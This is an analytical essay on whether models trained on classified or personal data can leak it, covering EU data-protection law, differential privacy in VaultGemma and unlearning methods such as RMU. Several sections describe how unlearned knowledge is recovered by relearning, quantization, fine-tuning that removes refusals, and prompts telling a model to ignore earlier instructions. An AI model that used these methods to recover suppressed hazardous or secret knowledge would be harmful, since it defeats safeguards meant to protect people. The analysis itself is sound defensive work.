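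The authority's reasoning starts with tokens, the fragments into which training breaks a name. The model learns mathematical relationships between these fragments and others. In the authority's view, a fragment contains no information about any person, unlike an identifier such as an internet address, which points to a particular connection. The authority knew that researchers had extracted personal details from models, but doubted that such attacks were practical enough to count in law.

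The argument from fragments would also imply that a text file contains no information about anyone, since the file is stored as a series of numbers for single letters and no single letter identifies a person. A file or model contains the information if the arrangement of its parts preserves it, and some models do preserve it for some names. GPT-2 had already produced one person's address and telephone number.

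Five months later the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a different position in Opinion 28/2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must judge each model on its facts. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining the training subjects' data is insignificant both by direct extraction from the model and through its answers to queries, whether or not the user was looking for personal data. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The GDPR no longer applies to a model that passes this test. If the developer can't show that its model passes, an authority may find that the developer has failed to meet its own obligations.

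This is the access rule with a burden of proof attached, which Executive Order 13526 lacks.

Suppose a German hospital fine-tunes an open-weight model on 20,000 discharge letters. To satisfy the board, it would first remove names and addresses from the letters, delete duplicates and leave out whatever the model doesn't need. These steps alone won't be enough, because a letter about a mayor with a rare disease identifies the patient without a name. The hospital would then test its own model against the attacks the board says to consider, including membership inference, the repetition of training text and the reconstruction of records. Finally, it would document this work for the authority.

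The opinion gives no number for "insignificant", and a hospital can rarely show that its risk is that low by testing alone. Even after 3,000 test queries without a leak, one answer in a thousand might still leak, so staff who asked 500 questions a day could see a leak every two days. To show that the risk is lower, the hospital needs either many more tests or a reason to think the letters can't be recovered from the weights, such as a training method that limits each letter's influence.

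The board also considers who can access the model, and would accept a different level of protection for one that only employees can use than for one that anyone can download. In September 2025 the Court of Justice went further in a dispute between two EU bodies over coded survey responses. It held that such data can be personal for someone who has the means to identify people and not personal for someone who doesn't. By that logic, the same weights might be personal data at the hospital, which still has the letters, but not at a company that received only the weights.

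A security classification has to account for the most capable party that might obtain the file. For intelligence reports, that may be a foreign agency that can check the file against its own records. Such an agency is quite likely to use methods on a list of informants that nobody is reasonably likely to use on a patient's letter.

### Expression and facts

Copyright protects how an author expresses something, but not the facts themselves. The Munich court relied on this distinction when it said that developers are allowed to transfer the bare information in a work into a model's parameters through training. It found OpenAI at fault for taking the wording as well.

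Classification protects facts, however they are worded. Suppose a classified report says that a named frigate will leave a certain port on 4 May to land a reconnaissance team. Asked about naval movements, a model trained on the report answers that a warship will sail from that port in early May with scouts aboard. The model has disclosed the secret without copying a sentence. A novelist whose work was paraphrased this way would have no copyright claim, but Executive Order 13526 includes paraphrasing and restating in its definition of derivative classification.

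The reverse also happens. The model might recite, word for word, an eighty-word paragraph on how to file corrections that opens every report and that the office has marked unclassified. By the Munich test this is plain memorisation, and it discloses nothing. (American law gives no copyright to works by federal employees in any case.)

A model can pass a copyright test and fail a secrecy test, or the reverse, because copyright protects wording while classification protects information. This limits what an agency can learn from the copyright cases and the research that informs them. A finding that a model doesn't reproduce its training text doesn't show whether it reveals the information in that text. Data protection law is a closer guide because, like classification, it protects information in any wording. For example, an answer that a patient has diabetes is personal data however the model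 phrases it.

The Munich court's account of how a file can contain something does carry over to classified information. The classification order disregards physical form, much as EU law counts reproduction in any form, and the court's reasons for ignoring the difference between stored text and learned probabilities apply equally to a Secret paragraph. It is no defence that nobody can locate the paragraph in the file, that the developer never meant the model to keep it, or that recovering it requires full access to the weights. The last point matters more, if anything, for secrets, because someone who stole the weights would have that access.

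Under either law, material can remain protected after it becomes public. OpenAI argued that the lyrics were already free to read online, and the court replied that one person's unauthorised use doesn't license another's. Under the executive order, a leak alone does not declassify information.

Copyright is a poor guide to whether a model's location matters for secrecy. Getty's import claim covered only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion. People who used the web version sent their requests to servers abroad, so Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, presumes that Stability could avoid liability by hosting the model outside the country, even if it lost the appeal. For a secret, it matters little which country the weights are in, because a user who can get an informant's name by asking the model has access to it, even if the weights never leave a guarded building.

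Copyright and classification also differ in their remedies, so the burden of proof should differ too. The Munich court pointed out that OpenAI can avoid the injunction by buying a licence, and GEMA can collect damages for past infringement. Courts can therefore wait for a rights holder to prove that a model contains a work, and Getty lost on a point it had not tried to prove. If an office waited for the same proof about its secret reports, the proof would usually come from a leak. The European board's approach, which requires the developer to show that the data can't realistically be recovered, suits secrets better than either court's.

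## VaultGemma and the guarantee of differential privacy

A developer that cannot satisfy the European board by testing alone could use differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one record in the training data can change the outcome of training. In September 2025 Google published the weights of VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights trained under such a limit from the start. *Google's VaultGemma shows the struggle to balance privacy and performance in AI*, published by The Decoder, concludes that, in theory, nobody could reconstruct confidential documents from VaultGemma even if Google had trained it on them. If that is right, an agency could train a model on Secret reports in the same way and mark the weights below Secret.

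### What the guarantee limits

A training method A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if the following holds for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set O of possible results:

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce different weights each time. Pr[A(D) ∈ O] is the probability that training on D produces one of the models in O, which might be all the models that output a particular name when asked who the informant is. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely that result can be with the record than without it. At ε = 0 the record makes no difference, and each increase of 1 multiplies the permitted ratio by e, about 2.7. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for unlikely cases that break the limit.

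The developer chooses what counts as one record, called the privacy unit. VaultGemma's unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. According to Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), ε is at most 2.0 and δ is at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, about one in nine billion. The calculations below omit δ.

Suppose the foreign ministry from the earlier example thinks there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that the intelligence office trained its model on one of the ministry's memos. If the memo fits in one sequence and the office used VaultGemma's ε, whatever the ministry finds in the stolen weights can multiply those odds by at most e², or about 7.39. The odds then become at most 7.39 to 99, a probability of about 6.9%. The guarantee therefore prevents a faint suspicion from becoming near-certainty, although a ministry that started at 50% could reach 88%.

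Better attacks can't get around this limit, an assurance that extraction tests can't offer. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states the general rule that later computation on the result can't weaken the guarantee unless it also uses the private data. A thief can read the weights directly, fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, or wait ten years for a better attack, and the ministry's 6.9% still holds.

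### How private training works

Ordinary training uses a batch of text to compute a change for each weight, and the list of these changes is called a gradient. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that DP-SGD, the usual private method, computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch. The program then clips each gradient, shrinking any that is longer than a fixed limit without changing its direction. If the limit is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Clipping prevents the large effect that a report unlike any other in the collection would normally have on the weights.

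The program adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to every number in the total, and divides by the number of records in the batch:

update = (sum of clipped gradients + noise) ÷ batch size

It uses the result to adjust the weights, then repeats the process with another batch. Each step reveals a little about the records in its batch, so the engineers also need to keep a running total of the privacy loss. In *LLM-CEG* (2026), which applies the method to patient records, software calculates the amount of noise needed to achieve a target ε over the whole run, and adds up the privacy loss step by step.

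Much of VaultGemma's privacy protection depends on an attacker not knowing which training steps used a given sequence, and the privacy accounting assumes that the attacker doesn't know. The training data held 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences. Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences chosen at random, so an average sequence was used in about four steps. In each of those steps, the sequence could change the summed gradient by at most the clipping limit, while the noise in the same direction had a standard deviation of 61% of that limit. An attacker who knew which steps to examine could therefore often detect the sequence.

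The noise needed to hide one record stays about the same size as the batch grows, so a larger batch dilutes it. This is why private training needs very large batches and a lot of data. Google had billions of sequences to train on, but the intelligence office has ten thousand reports.

### What Google gained and lost

The VaultGemma team also tested the model for memorisation. They took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. They detected no memorisation, whereas every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison had memorised some text. Short prompts can miss much of what a model has memorised, as the experiments with *Beloved* showed, so the differential privacy guarantee is stronger evidence than the test.

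In a footnote, the *VaultGemma* report denies implying that a model "contains" its training data in the sense of holding a copy. The idea that a model holds no copy is easier to accept for VaultGemma than for a model that can reproduce almost all of *Harry Potter*.

Differential privacy made the model much worse. The table compares its percentage scores with those of GPT-2, released in 2019, and Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without that protection.

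| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| ARC-E (easier science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |

*VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of the model, puts its performance level with that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The drop on TriviaQA is the largest of the three, which makes sense because many trivia answers appear in few documents, and private training suppresses information that rare. A model trained on intelligence would have the same weakness with names, dates and places.

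A privately trained model may also give a false answer where it has failed to learn the true one. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles from a title and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained before those Wikipedia articles existed, scored 39.1%. The researchers found that private training spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. An analyst who asked such a model for an informant's name might get the name of an innocent person.

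### Private training since VaultGemma

No larger open model trained privately from scratch seems to have appeared by late November 2026. Size is part of the difficulty. McKenna and colleagues found that, for a given amount of computing, the best model size is typically at least ten times smaller with differential privacy than without it. In *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) show that under the usual scaling rules, the useful part of each update shrinks with the square root of layer width, so a model four times as wide gets half as much. They propose a way to carry over training settings from small private models to larger ones, but their experiments went only as far as GPT-2.

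Most of the newer work fine-tunes existing models instead. Amer Sinha, who worked on VaultGemma, gave a talk in June 2026, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, on the private fine-tuning of Gemma models on companies' own data. In *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (2026), Ullah, Aketi and colleagues at Meta reduced the memory and computing that clipping requires and tested their method on a Llama model with 1 billion weights. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies private fine-tuning to a model that completes programmers' code.

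The VaultGemma team warns that private fine-tuning can create a false sense of security, because it does not protect text the original model has already memorised. This is a serious objection for a company that trained its original model on people's personal details. It matters less to the intelligence office, because its starting model is public and was trained on someone else's data. Only the fine-tuning uses Secret reports, so the office would need to protect that step.

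The office might not get a useful model, however. Ramesh and colleagues privately fine-tuned GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, a number of documents comparable to the office's. For 124 articles on AI, many of them about products newer than the model, Wikipedia supported 32.9% of the model's claims before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Private fine-tuning gave 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at the stricter ε = 8, where the model had apparently learned nothing about the new products. It did slightly better on science topics, which its earlier training data had probably covered. An agency usually fine-tunes a model on its reports because they contain information that wasn't in that earlier data.

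### A report longer than one sequence

VaultGemma's guarantee covers single sequences, but a report of 6,000 tokens takes up at least six. The limit for a group of k records is k × ε, so the report's ε is 6 × 2 = 12. The ministry could then multiply its odds by e¹², or about 160,000. That could raise a 1% suspicion to 99.9%, so the guarantee does almost nothing to stop the ministry from learning whether the office had the memo.

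Two details of Google's training weaken the limit further. Engineers packed documents end to end into sequences, so a 6,000-token report would usually begin partway through one sequence and extend into a seventh. They also included some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts separately under the guarantee. For seven copies of a report that spans six sequences, ε is 84. Even the office's reports of about a thousand tokens would mostly straddle two sequences, which gives an ε of 4 and a factor of about 55. The office could avoid this split by giving each report its own sequence.

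Multiplying ε by the number of records slightly overstates the risk. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) derive the exact limit for several copies of a text. Under their formula, six copies at ε = 2 could change the probability of a positive test result by up to 99.75 percentage points, compared with 99.999 when ε is simply multiplied. The difference is far too small to help the office.

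However, a weak limit on detecting the memo can still strongly limit recovery of its contents. Che and colleagues prove that if an adversary has a small probability κ of guessing a secret without the model, access to the model can raise that probability to at most e^ε × κ. The table applies their result to different kinds of secrets.

| Secret | Chance of guessing it without the model | Limit if one sequence reveals it | Limit if all six sequences reveal it |
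|---|---|---|---|
| Informant among 200 officials | 1 in 200 | 1 in 27 | No useful limit |
| Sailing date within a year | 1 in 365 | 1 in 49 | No useful limit |
| Four-digit code number | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,353 | No useful limit |
| One person among 8 billion | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1 in 49,000 |

The report's exact wording is better protected than any of these. If each token is as hard to predict as one choice in eight, the report's 6,000 tokens carry 18,000 bits. An ε of 12 gives the adversary the equivalent of about 17 bits, and an ε of 84 gives about 121. The Decoder is therefore right that nobody could reconstruct a long confidential document from a model like VaultGemma, unless the document recurred far more often than these figures assume. But a foreign intelligence service that has narrowed its search to 200 officials needs fewer than 8 bits to identify the informant.

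The last column also assumes that the secret appears throughout the report. If the informant's name occurs in only one of the six sequences, the limit for one sequence applies to it. The other five might still describe the informant's job and travels, which would make the name easier to guess.

### Secrets that many records share

Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that differential privacy protects individual records, but a secret shared in ordinary language usually appears in several. In their example, Alice tells Bob by text message that she is getting divorced, and Bob tells Charlie. Deleting everything Alice wrote would leave Bob's message to Charlie in the training data, so a guarantee that covers all of Alice's messages would not protect the news of her divorce.

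Under the k × ε rule, protection weakens as more records share a piece of information. That suits facts such as the capital of France, but Brown and colleagues point out that people may share a secret widely within a group and still keep it from everyone else. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial and legal documents, for over a year before publishing anything. Governments routinely share secrets this way. If 300 of the office's reports mention one informant, and each fits in its own sequence, the informant's ε is 600. With an ε that large, the guarantee offers no meaningful protection for any name, even though the informant may be the most important secret in the collection.

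Deduplication helps little here because the wording differs between reports. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) lists related text records as one reason accurate privacy accounting is difficult for language models.

The guarantee also permits a model to learn anything that would still be clear from the collection if any one record were missing. Sinha and McKenna say that VaultGemma has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that many sequences support. Google wants that behaviour in a public model. In the office's model, it could reveal a secret that no single report contains. If 2,000 reports discuss the same port, removing any one of them would not hide the office's interest in it. From many routine entries, the model could also learn that a fleet sails two days after a certain tanker arrives.

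The extraction limit in the table doesn't prevent this either, because Che and colleagues treat whatever the rest of the training data reveals as something the adversary already knows. A model can therefore satisfy the guarantee for every report and still reveal the sailing date, even though officials classify a compilation because of what its items reveal together.

Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text meant for the public. That would rule out the Pentagon's plan, and it is too strict for models that stay inside an agency. They accept one exception, a model fine-tuned on one user's private data and available only to that user. A model trained on one compartment's reports, and available only to analysts who may read all of them, is close to this exception.

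They acknowledge another objection to their argument, that private training often works better than the formal limit suggests. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data and repeated each one between 1 and 50 times. After ordinary fine-tuning of a small Llama model, the researchers extracted 16.4% of the details that appeared five times and 94.7% of those that appeared 20 times. With the noise added by private fine-tuning at ε = 5, they recovered none in 9,600 tests across four models, even though the formal ε for a detail repeated 50 times was 250, which guarantees nothing.

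This is good evidence that private training reduces leaks even when a secret recurs. But the office would again be relying on the failure of particular attacks, and differential privacy was attractive because it avoided that. Noor and colleagues could only query the models, and took at most ten random answers to each prompt. Someone who held the weights could do much more. Private training also made the models, which had between 1 and 2 billion weights, less accurate. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the Llama model's accuracy fell from 78.8% to 47.4%, and VaultGemma's fell from 54.1% to 32.4%, about what guessing among the three possible answers would give.

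An agency could easily misread VaultGemma's guarantee. Google's private training protects the data Google used, but not data that someone adds later without the same precautions. In the same experiment, Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma in the ordinary way and recovered 45.8% of the details that appeared 50 times. If the office started from VaultGemma and fine-tuned it normally on Secret reports, the guarantee would not cover those reports.

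### Larger units and their price

The natural reply to Brown and colleagues is to protect a larger unit than a sequence. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting all of a user's data would be better where developers can tell which data belong to whom. Companies widely do this, according to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making synthetic data. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) compares two methods. The first protects each record strictly enough that the total privacy loss across a user's records remains acceptable. For a six-sequence report to have an ε of 2, each sequence would need an ε of one third. The second samples users at random and limits each user's total influence on the model.

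The office could apply the second method to its sources by treating all the reports from one informant as a single unit. If the ten thousand reports came from 200 informants, the program would average over 200 units instead of 10,000. If every training step used the whole collection, the same noise would be 50 times larger relative to the average contribution. GPT-J learned almost nothing about new products from fine-tuning on 20,000 articles at ε = 8, so the office could hardly expect its model to learn much from 200 units.

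Dividing the data into units is also difficult, because one report may mention three informants and so belong to three units. *How to DP-fy Your Data* recommends user-level protection where each secret is closely tied to one user, and warns that this protection can't prevent leaks in other cases. Brown and colleagues describe the ideal as "secret-level" privacy, in which adding or removing any one secret would barely affect the model. That would require someone to identify every secret and every passage that reveals it.

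An agency is better placed to group its reports by the secrets they contain before training than a company is to do the same with millions of private messages. Its classification guides already list the sensitive elements of each programme, and its staff may know which reports depend on a particular source. But they could not group reports by a connection that nobody has noticed. If the whole collection reveals a secret, the unit protected must be the whole collection, and with a small ε the model would then be almost the same as one that had never seen the reports.

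Hospital records fit the guarantee much better. The German hospital with 20,000 discharge letters could treat all the letters about one patient as a unit. Most of what it must keep private concerns individual patients, and it wants the model to learn patterns across the collection, such as how a disease usually progresses. There would be exceptions, such as a mother's discharge letter that reveals her daughter's genetic condition. But the hospital could give the data protection authority a numerical privacy bound that holds against future attacks. Person-level protection could also support the proposed safe harbour for Americans' information, if an agency could find every report that mentioned each person.

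The guarantee alone could justify a lower marking for a model trained on classified reports only if each secret stayed within one protected unit, the ε for the whole unit was small, and the patterns across the collection were unclassified. Maintenance reports on separate pieces of equipment might qualify if their overall failure rate was unclassified. The office's intelligence reports would not, because they repeatedly mention the same informants and ports. Training with differential privacy would still make a stolen copy of the office's model less useful, but the office should keep the weights marked Secret.

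## Removing hazardous knowledge from trained models

Differential privacy works only during training, so it can't help an agency that has already trained a model in the ordinary way. If engineers could remove a secret from the model's weights and check that it was gone, as security staff can when they wipe a disk, the agency could lower the model's classification. Unlearning attempts this by changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. The best-known public trial of unlearning dealt with dangerous biology and computer hacking.

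### The WMDP questions and the RMU method

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) set out to measure and remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The benchmark, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions that cost more than $200,000 to develop. The conference version has 3,668 questions, which *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) divides into roughly 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four answer choices, so a model that guesses scores about 25%.

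The questions are proxies because they ask about knowledge that leads up to, resembles or forms part of the dangerous information, not the dangerous information itself. Experts flagged 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and the researchers kept these as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning with an early version of the method.

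An agency might want to borrow this design because it would let people without clearances test a model. It works for biology because a model that can answer questions about one part of a field can usually answer questions about neighbouring parts. The facts in intelligence reports are less predictably related. Whether a model can give a port's depth is a poor guide to whether it can name an informant there.

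The unlearning method is called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). As text passes through a language model, each layer of arithmetic produces a list of numbers, called activations, for the next layer to use. RMU trains the model further with a loss that has two parts:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the activations on hazardous text move towards a fixed random direction, which deprives later layers of useful input. The retain loss stays low if the activations on ordinary Wikipedia text remain close to their original values. The coefficient α scales the retain loss. RMU changes the weights in only three layers, so most of the weight file is unchanged.

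The table gives each model's percentage score before and after RMU. MMLU is a widely used test of general knowledge.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

After unlearning, Zephyr's lead over guessing in biology shrank from 38.7 points to 6.2, and its MMLU score fell by one point. Of three earlier methods the researchers tried, the one that removed the most biology knowledge left Zephyr with 43.8% accuracy in biology and lowered its MMLU score by 6.9 points. Although its overall MMLU score fell only slightly with the new method, Zephyr lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. The researchers did not try to unlearn chemistry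 because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

Li and colleagues argued that RMU does more than hide knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the model's activations, which did only slightly better than chance. An automated attack on two sample questions was still producing gibberish after seven hours. They mainly had in mind companies that keep their weights private and serve the model from their own servers. The office would need much more than this, because a lower marking has to be safe even if an adversary gets the weights.

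### Removing data or suppressing answers

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that people use "unlearning" for two different goals. Removal eliminates the influence of particular training data on the weights. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely, either by adjusting the trained model or by putting a filter around it. By this definition, RMU is suppression, because it adjusts the trained weights to make the model worse at one subject.

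The only sure way to remove a document is to train a new model without it. Researchers often call this the "gold standard", but it is often too expensive for large models. Some methods, usually called exact unlearning, give the same guarantee with less work because engineers prepare for deletion before training begins. For example, the office could divide its ten thousand reports into ten equal batches and train a separate adapter on each. To delete one report, it would retrain one adapter on the remaining 999 reports in that batch and leave the other nine adapters alone. Engineers cannot apply these methods to a model already trained in the usual way.

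Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead. Some methods come with a proof that the result is probably similar to a retrained model, but the proofs depend on assumptions that may not hold in practice. Nearly all of these methods are for older kinds of model, such as classifiers, and most unlearning methods for language models have no such proof.

Even exact removal takes out documents rather than knowledge. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw Mickey Mouse, because those pictures include people's own photographs of the character. Similarly, if the office retrained without the one report that gives a fleet's sailing date, the model might still infer the date from reports on fuel and leave. Staff would have to find every report that helps reveal the date, which is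 the same difficulty they faced in choosing a privacy unit.

Suppression has its own drawback for classified work. A filter needs information about Spider-Man to block Spider-Man. A filter that stops a model from naming informants would likewise need to recognise their names, so the filter would be as secret as the reports.

Bogen and colleagues suggest that courts and regulators accept reasonable efforts at unlearning instead of demanding perfect results. That standard may suit copyright, but it is a poor one for protecting an informant's name.

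### How suppressed knowledge returns

A test for removal has to distinguish information still in the model's weights from information the test itself adds. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, did this by training a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have unlearned, then asking it about the others. Because they chose the facts so that neither group could be inferred from the other, correct answers about the second group must come from information the model had retained. Current methods did badly on average, with this training restoring 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning.

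RMU did no better in later work. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment that returned an RMU model's biology score to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. The experiment didn't change any of the model's weights, so the knowledge must still have been in them. The survey repeats the original researchers' conclusion that unlearning is about as easy to undo as the training that teaches models to refuse requests.

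Compressing a model can also undo unlearning. Engineers often use quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits, so that a model can run on cheaper machines. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) describes a model that retained 13% of its knowledge of a set of books after unlearning, but showed about 89% after quantization. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding often cancelled the change. If unlearning turns a weight of 0.4213 into 0.4187, both versions round to 0.42. An office that compressed its model to fit a smaller computer could restore the hazardous knowledge by accident.

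Other results are harder to interpret. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model treated with a standard unlearning method answered 26% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. After brief training on the material it was supposed to forget, it answered 51% correctly. Some of that gain may be new learning, since training on biology improves any capable model's performance in biology.

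For hazardous science, it hardly matters whether the knowledge was removed or only hidden, because the papers are public. Even if the developer removed every trace, someone who holds the weights can retrain the model on the papers or paste one into a prompt. An adversary shouldn't have the office's reports to teach from, so the office needs to know whether the weights still contain them. Deeb and Roger's design tests that much more directly than a rising score does.

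The paper also reports signs that facts learned in a later round of fine-tuning are easier to remove from a model than facts from its original training. This is mildly good news for the office, whose model learned its secrets through fine-tuning. The paper presents the finding as a warning that other researchers' tests may make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

### Distillation and other recent methods

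Researchers have made good progress on unlearning that survives compression. *KUDA* (2026) reports a method whose effects last when each weight is cut to 8 or even 4 bits, although the 4-bit models are somewhat less useful. The effects of the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also mostly last at 4 bits. After compression, the models' knowledge of the books they were meant to forget fell slightly, but their knowledge of news articles rose by 9.4 points, to 28.8 out of 100.

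Further training remains the harder problem. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (February 2026) tested well-known methods on WMDP biology, and none prevented relearning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (February 2026) found the same for every method it tried, including its own. It also found that applying the unlearning update again restores some of the effect with little computation. That would help the office if it regularly fine-tuned its own model, but a thief would have no reason to reapply the update.

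Newer papers report better results. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) presents a method that reduces, but does not stop, a model's recovery of biology and cybersecurity knowledge. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* reports that its method prevents the jump from 26% to 51%. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), researchers made models forget a tenth of a dataset and then retrained them on a tenth of the forgotten part. The best version stayed close to a model that had never seen the forgotten data. These are real improvements, but RMU also passed its inventors' tests before other researchers broke it.

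Researchers have tested removing knowledge through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical. When they trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A new model with random starting weights, trained to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

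The experiment shows a serious problem with clearing a model by questioning it. Two models gave practically the same answers, so an official who followed the output rule would have treated them alike, even though one still had Korean in its weights.

It also suggests a remedy. Engineers can suppress the unwanted knowledge in the old model, then have a fresh model imitate it, so that the new weights never come into contact with the original data. Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old ones:

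starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The old weights are unchanged at α = 0 and completely erased when α and β are both 1. Values in between erase less but require less computing. In tests on Korean and on multiplication and division, the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% as much computing as that model and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

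The method worked less well on WMDP. It slowed relearning in a Google model with 2 billion weights, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they trained it too briefly, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original training. They may be right, but nobody seems to have run the full-length experiment on a large model. Korean and multiplication are also broad skills that a model learns from many thousands of examples, and a method that removes them may still miss a single name. There is also no proof that the old model's outputs, which include a probability for every possible next word, carry no trace of what it was supposed to forget.

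Using distillation doesn't guarantee removal either. *DUET* (2026) trains a model to imitate one that has instructions to avoid a subject. The trained model's score on questions about Harry Potter fell from 39.99 to 5.98, and rose only to 7.27 when users told it to ignore earlier instructions. That is good suppression, and it would hinder casual attempts to get the information. But the test used only prompts, so it can't show what someone with the weights could recover.

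Some methods work only during the original training, so they cannot remove knowledge from an existing model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) steers knowledge of a chosen subject into particular weights, which engineers can later delete. Knowledge from unlabelled passages on the subject mostly ended up in those weights too, which helps when staff make labelling mistakes. *DETER* (2026) suppresses a subject during training, in addition to leaving out documents about it, and reports more than twice RMU's resistance to relearning.

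### When classified data turns up in the training set

In security terms, a spill happens when classified information gets onto a system that isn't approved for it. The US national policy on spills is CNSSP-18, listed in the cybersecurity policy chart from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. Cleaning up a spill of ordinary files is familiar work, and Carahsoft, which supplies software to government agencies, describes tools that identify the misplaced files, contain them and sanitise the storage.

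A language model is harder to clean because nobody can remove a single report from its weights. Ahmadi, Green and colleagues at a defence contractor warn in *Are LLMs Too Smart for Their Own Good?* (2024) that a model's classification may keep rising until the model is useless for its original purpose.

Suppose the office finds that one of its ten thousand Secret reports should have been Top Secret. This is quite likely, because the Air Force admits to high error rates in its markings. If one report in a thousand were marked too low, the collection would contain about ten such reports, and the office might discover them one at a time over several years.

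Retraining is the best option here. By the earlier estimate, fine-tuning the public model again on the remaining 9,999 reports takes about 18 minutes on one chip. Staff must also check whether any of those reports repeats the Top Secret information, test the new model, and find copies of the old one. Copies may be in backups or on analysts' machines, and another unit may have taken the model from the Pentagon's shared catalogue and trained it further.

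The sums change completely if the spill is in a model's original training data. By the same rule of six operations per weight per token, a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text needs

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about 4.4 million hours on the same chip. Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra, both of them old models by now. Even if Lee and colleagues' savings held at that size, which nobody has shown, the bill would fall by less than half.

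A department loses little by destroying a model without replacing it if the model was already retired, for example after a change of suppliers. If the model is in daily use, the department loses all of its capabilities, including those learned from the 9,999 reports that posed no problem.

The office could also keep the model and mark it Top Secret. This needs no new training and suits a model whose users mostly hold Top Secret clearances. Everyone else would lose access, and the office would still have to clean the Secret machines that held the file. The higher marking also would not enforce need-to-know if the report belongs to a compartment. Under the Pentagon's guide to cyber risk in AI, a system's authorising official decides whether to put it in a different category. NIST, the US standards agency, is still developing security controls that cover training data and model weights.

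ODNI's directive also lets an intelligence agency keep the Secret marking on a model's answers if the model has no reasonable potential to reveal the report. Testing for one known report is far easier than testing for ten thousand, because staff can check every passage and sensitive fact in it. The office would gain little from this testing, since the obvious comparison is a model retrained without the report, and once the office has that model it should use it. For a model that cost $100 million, testing may be the only affordable option.

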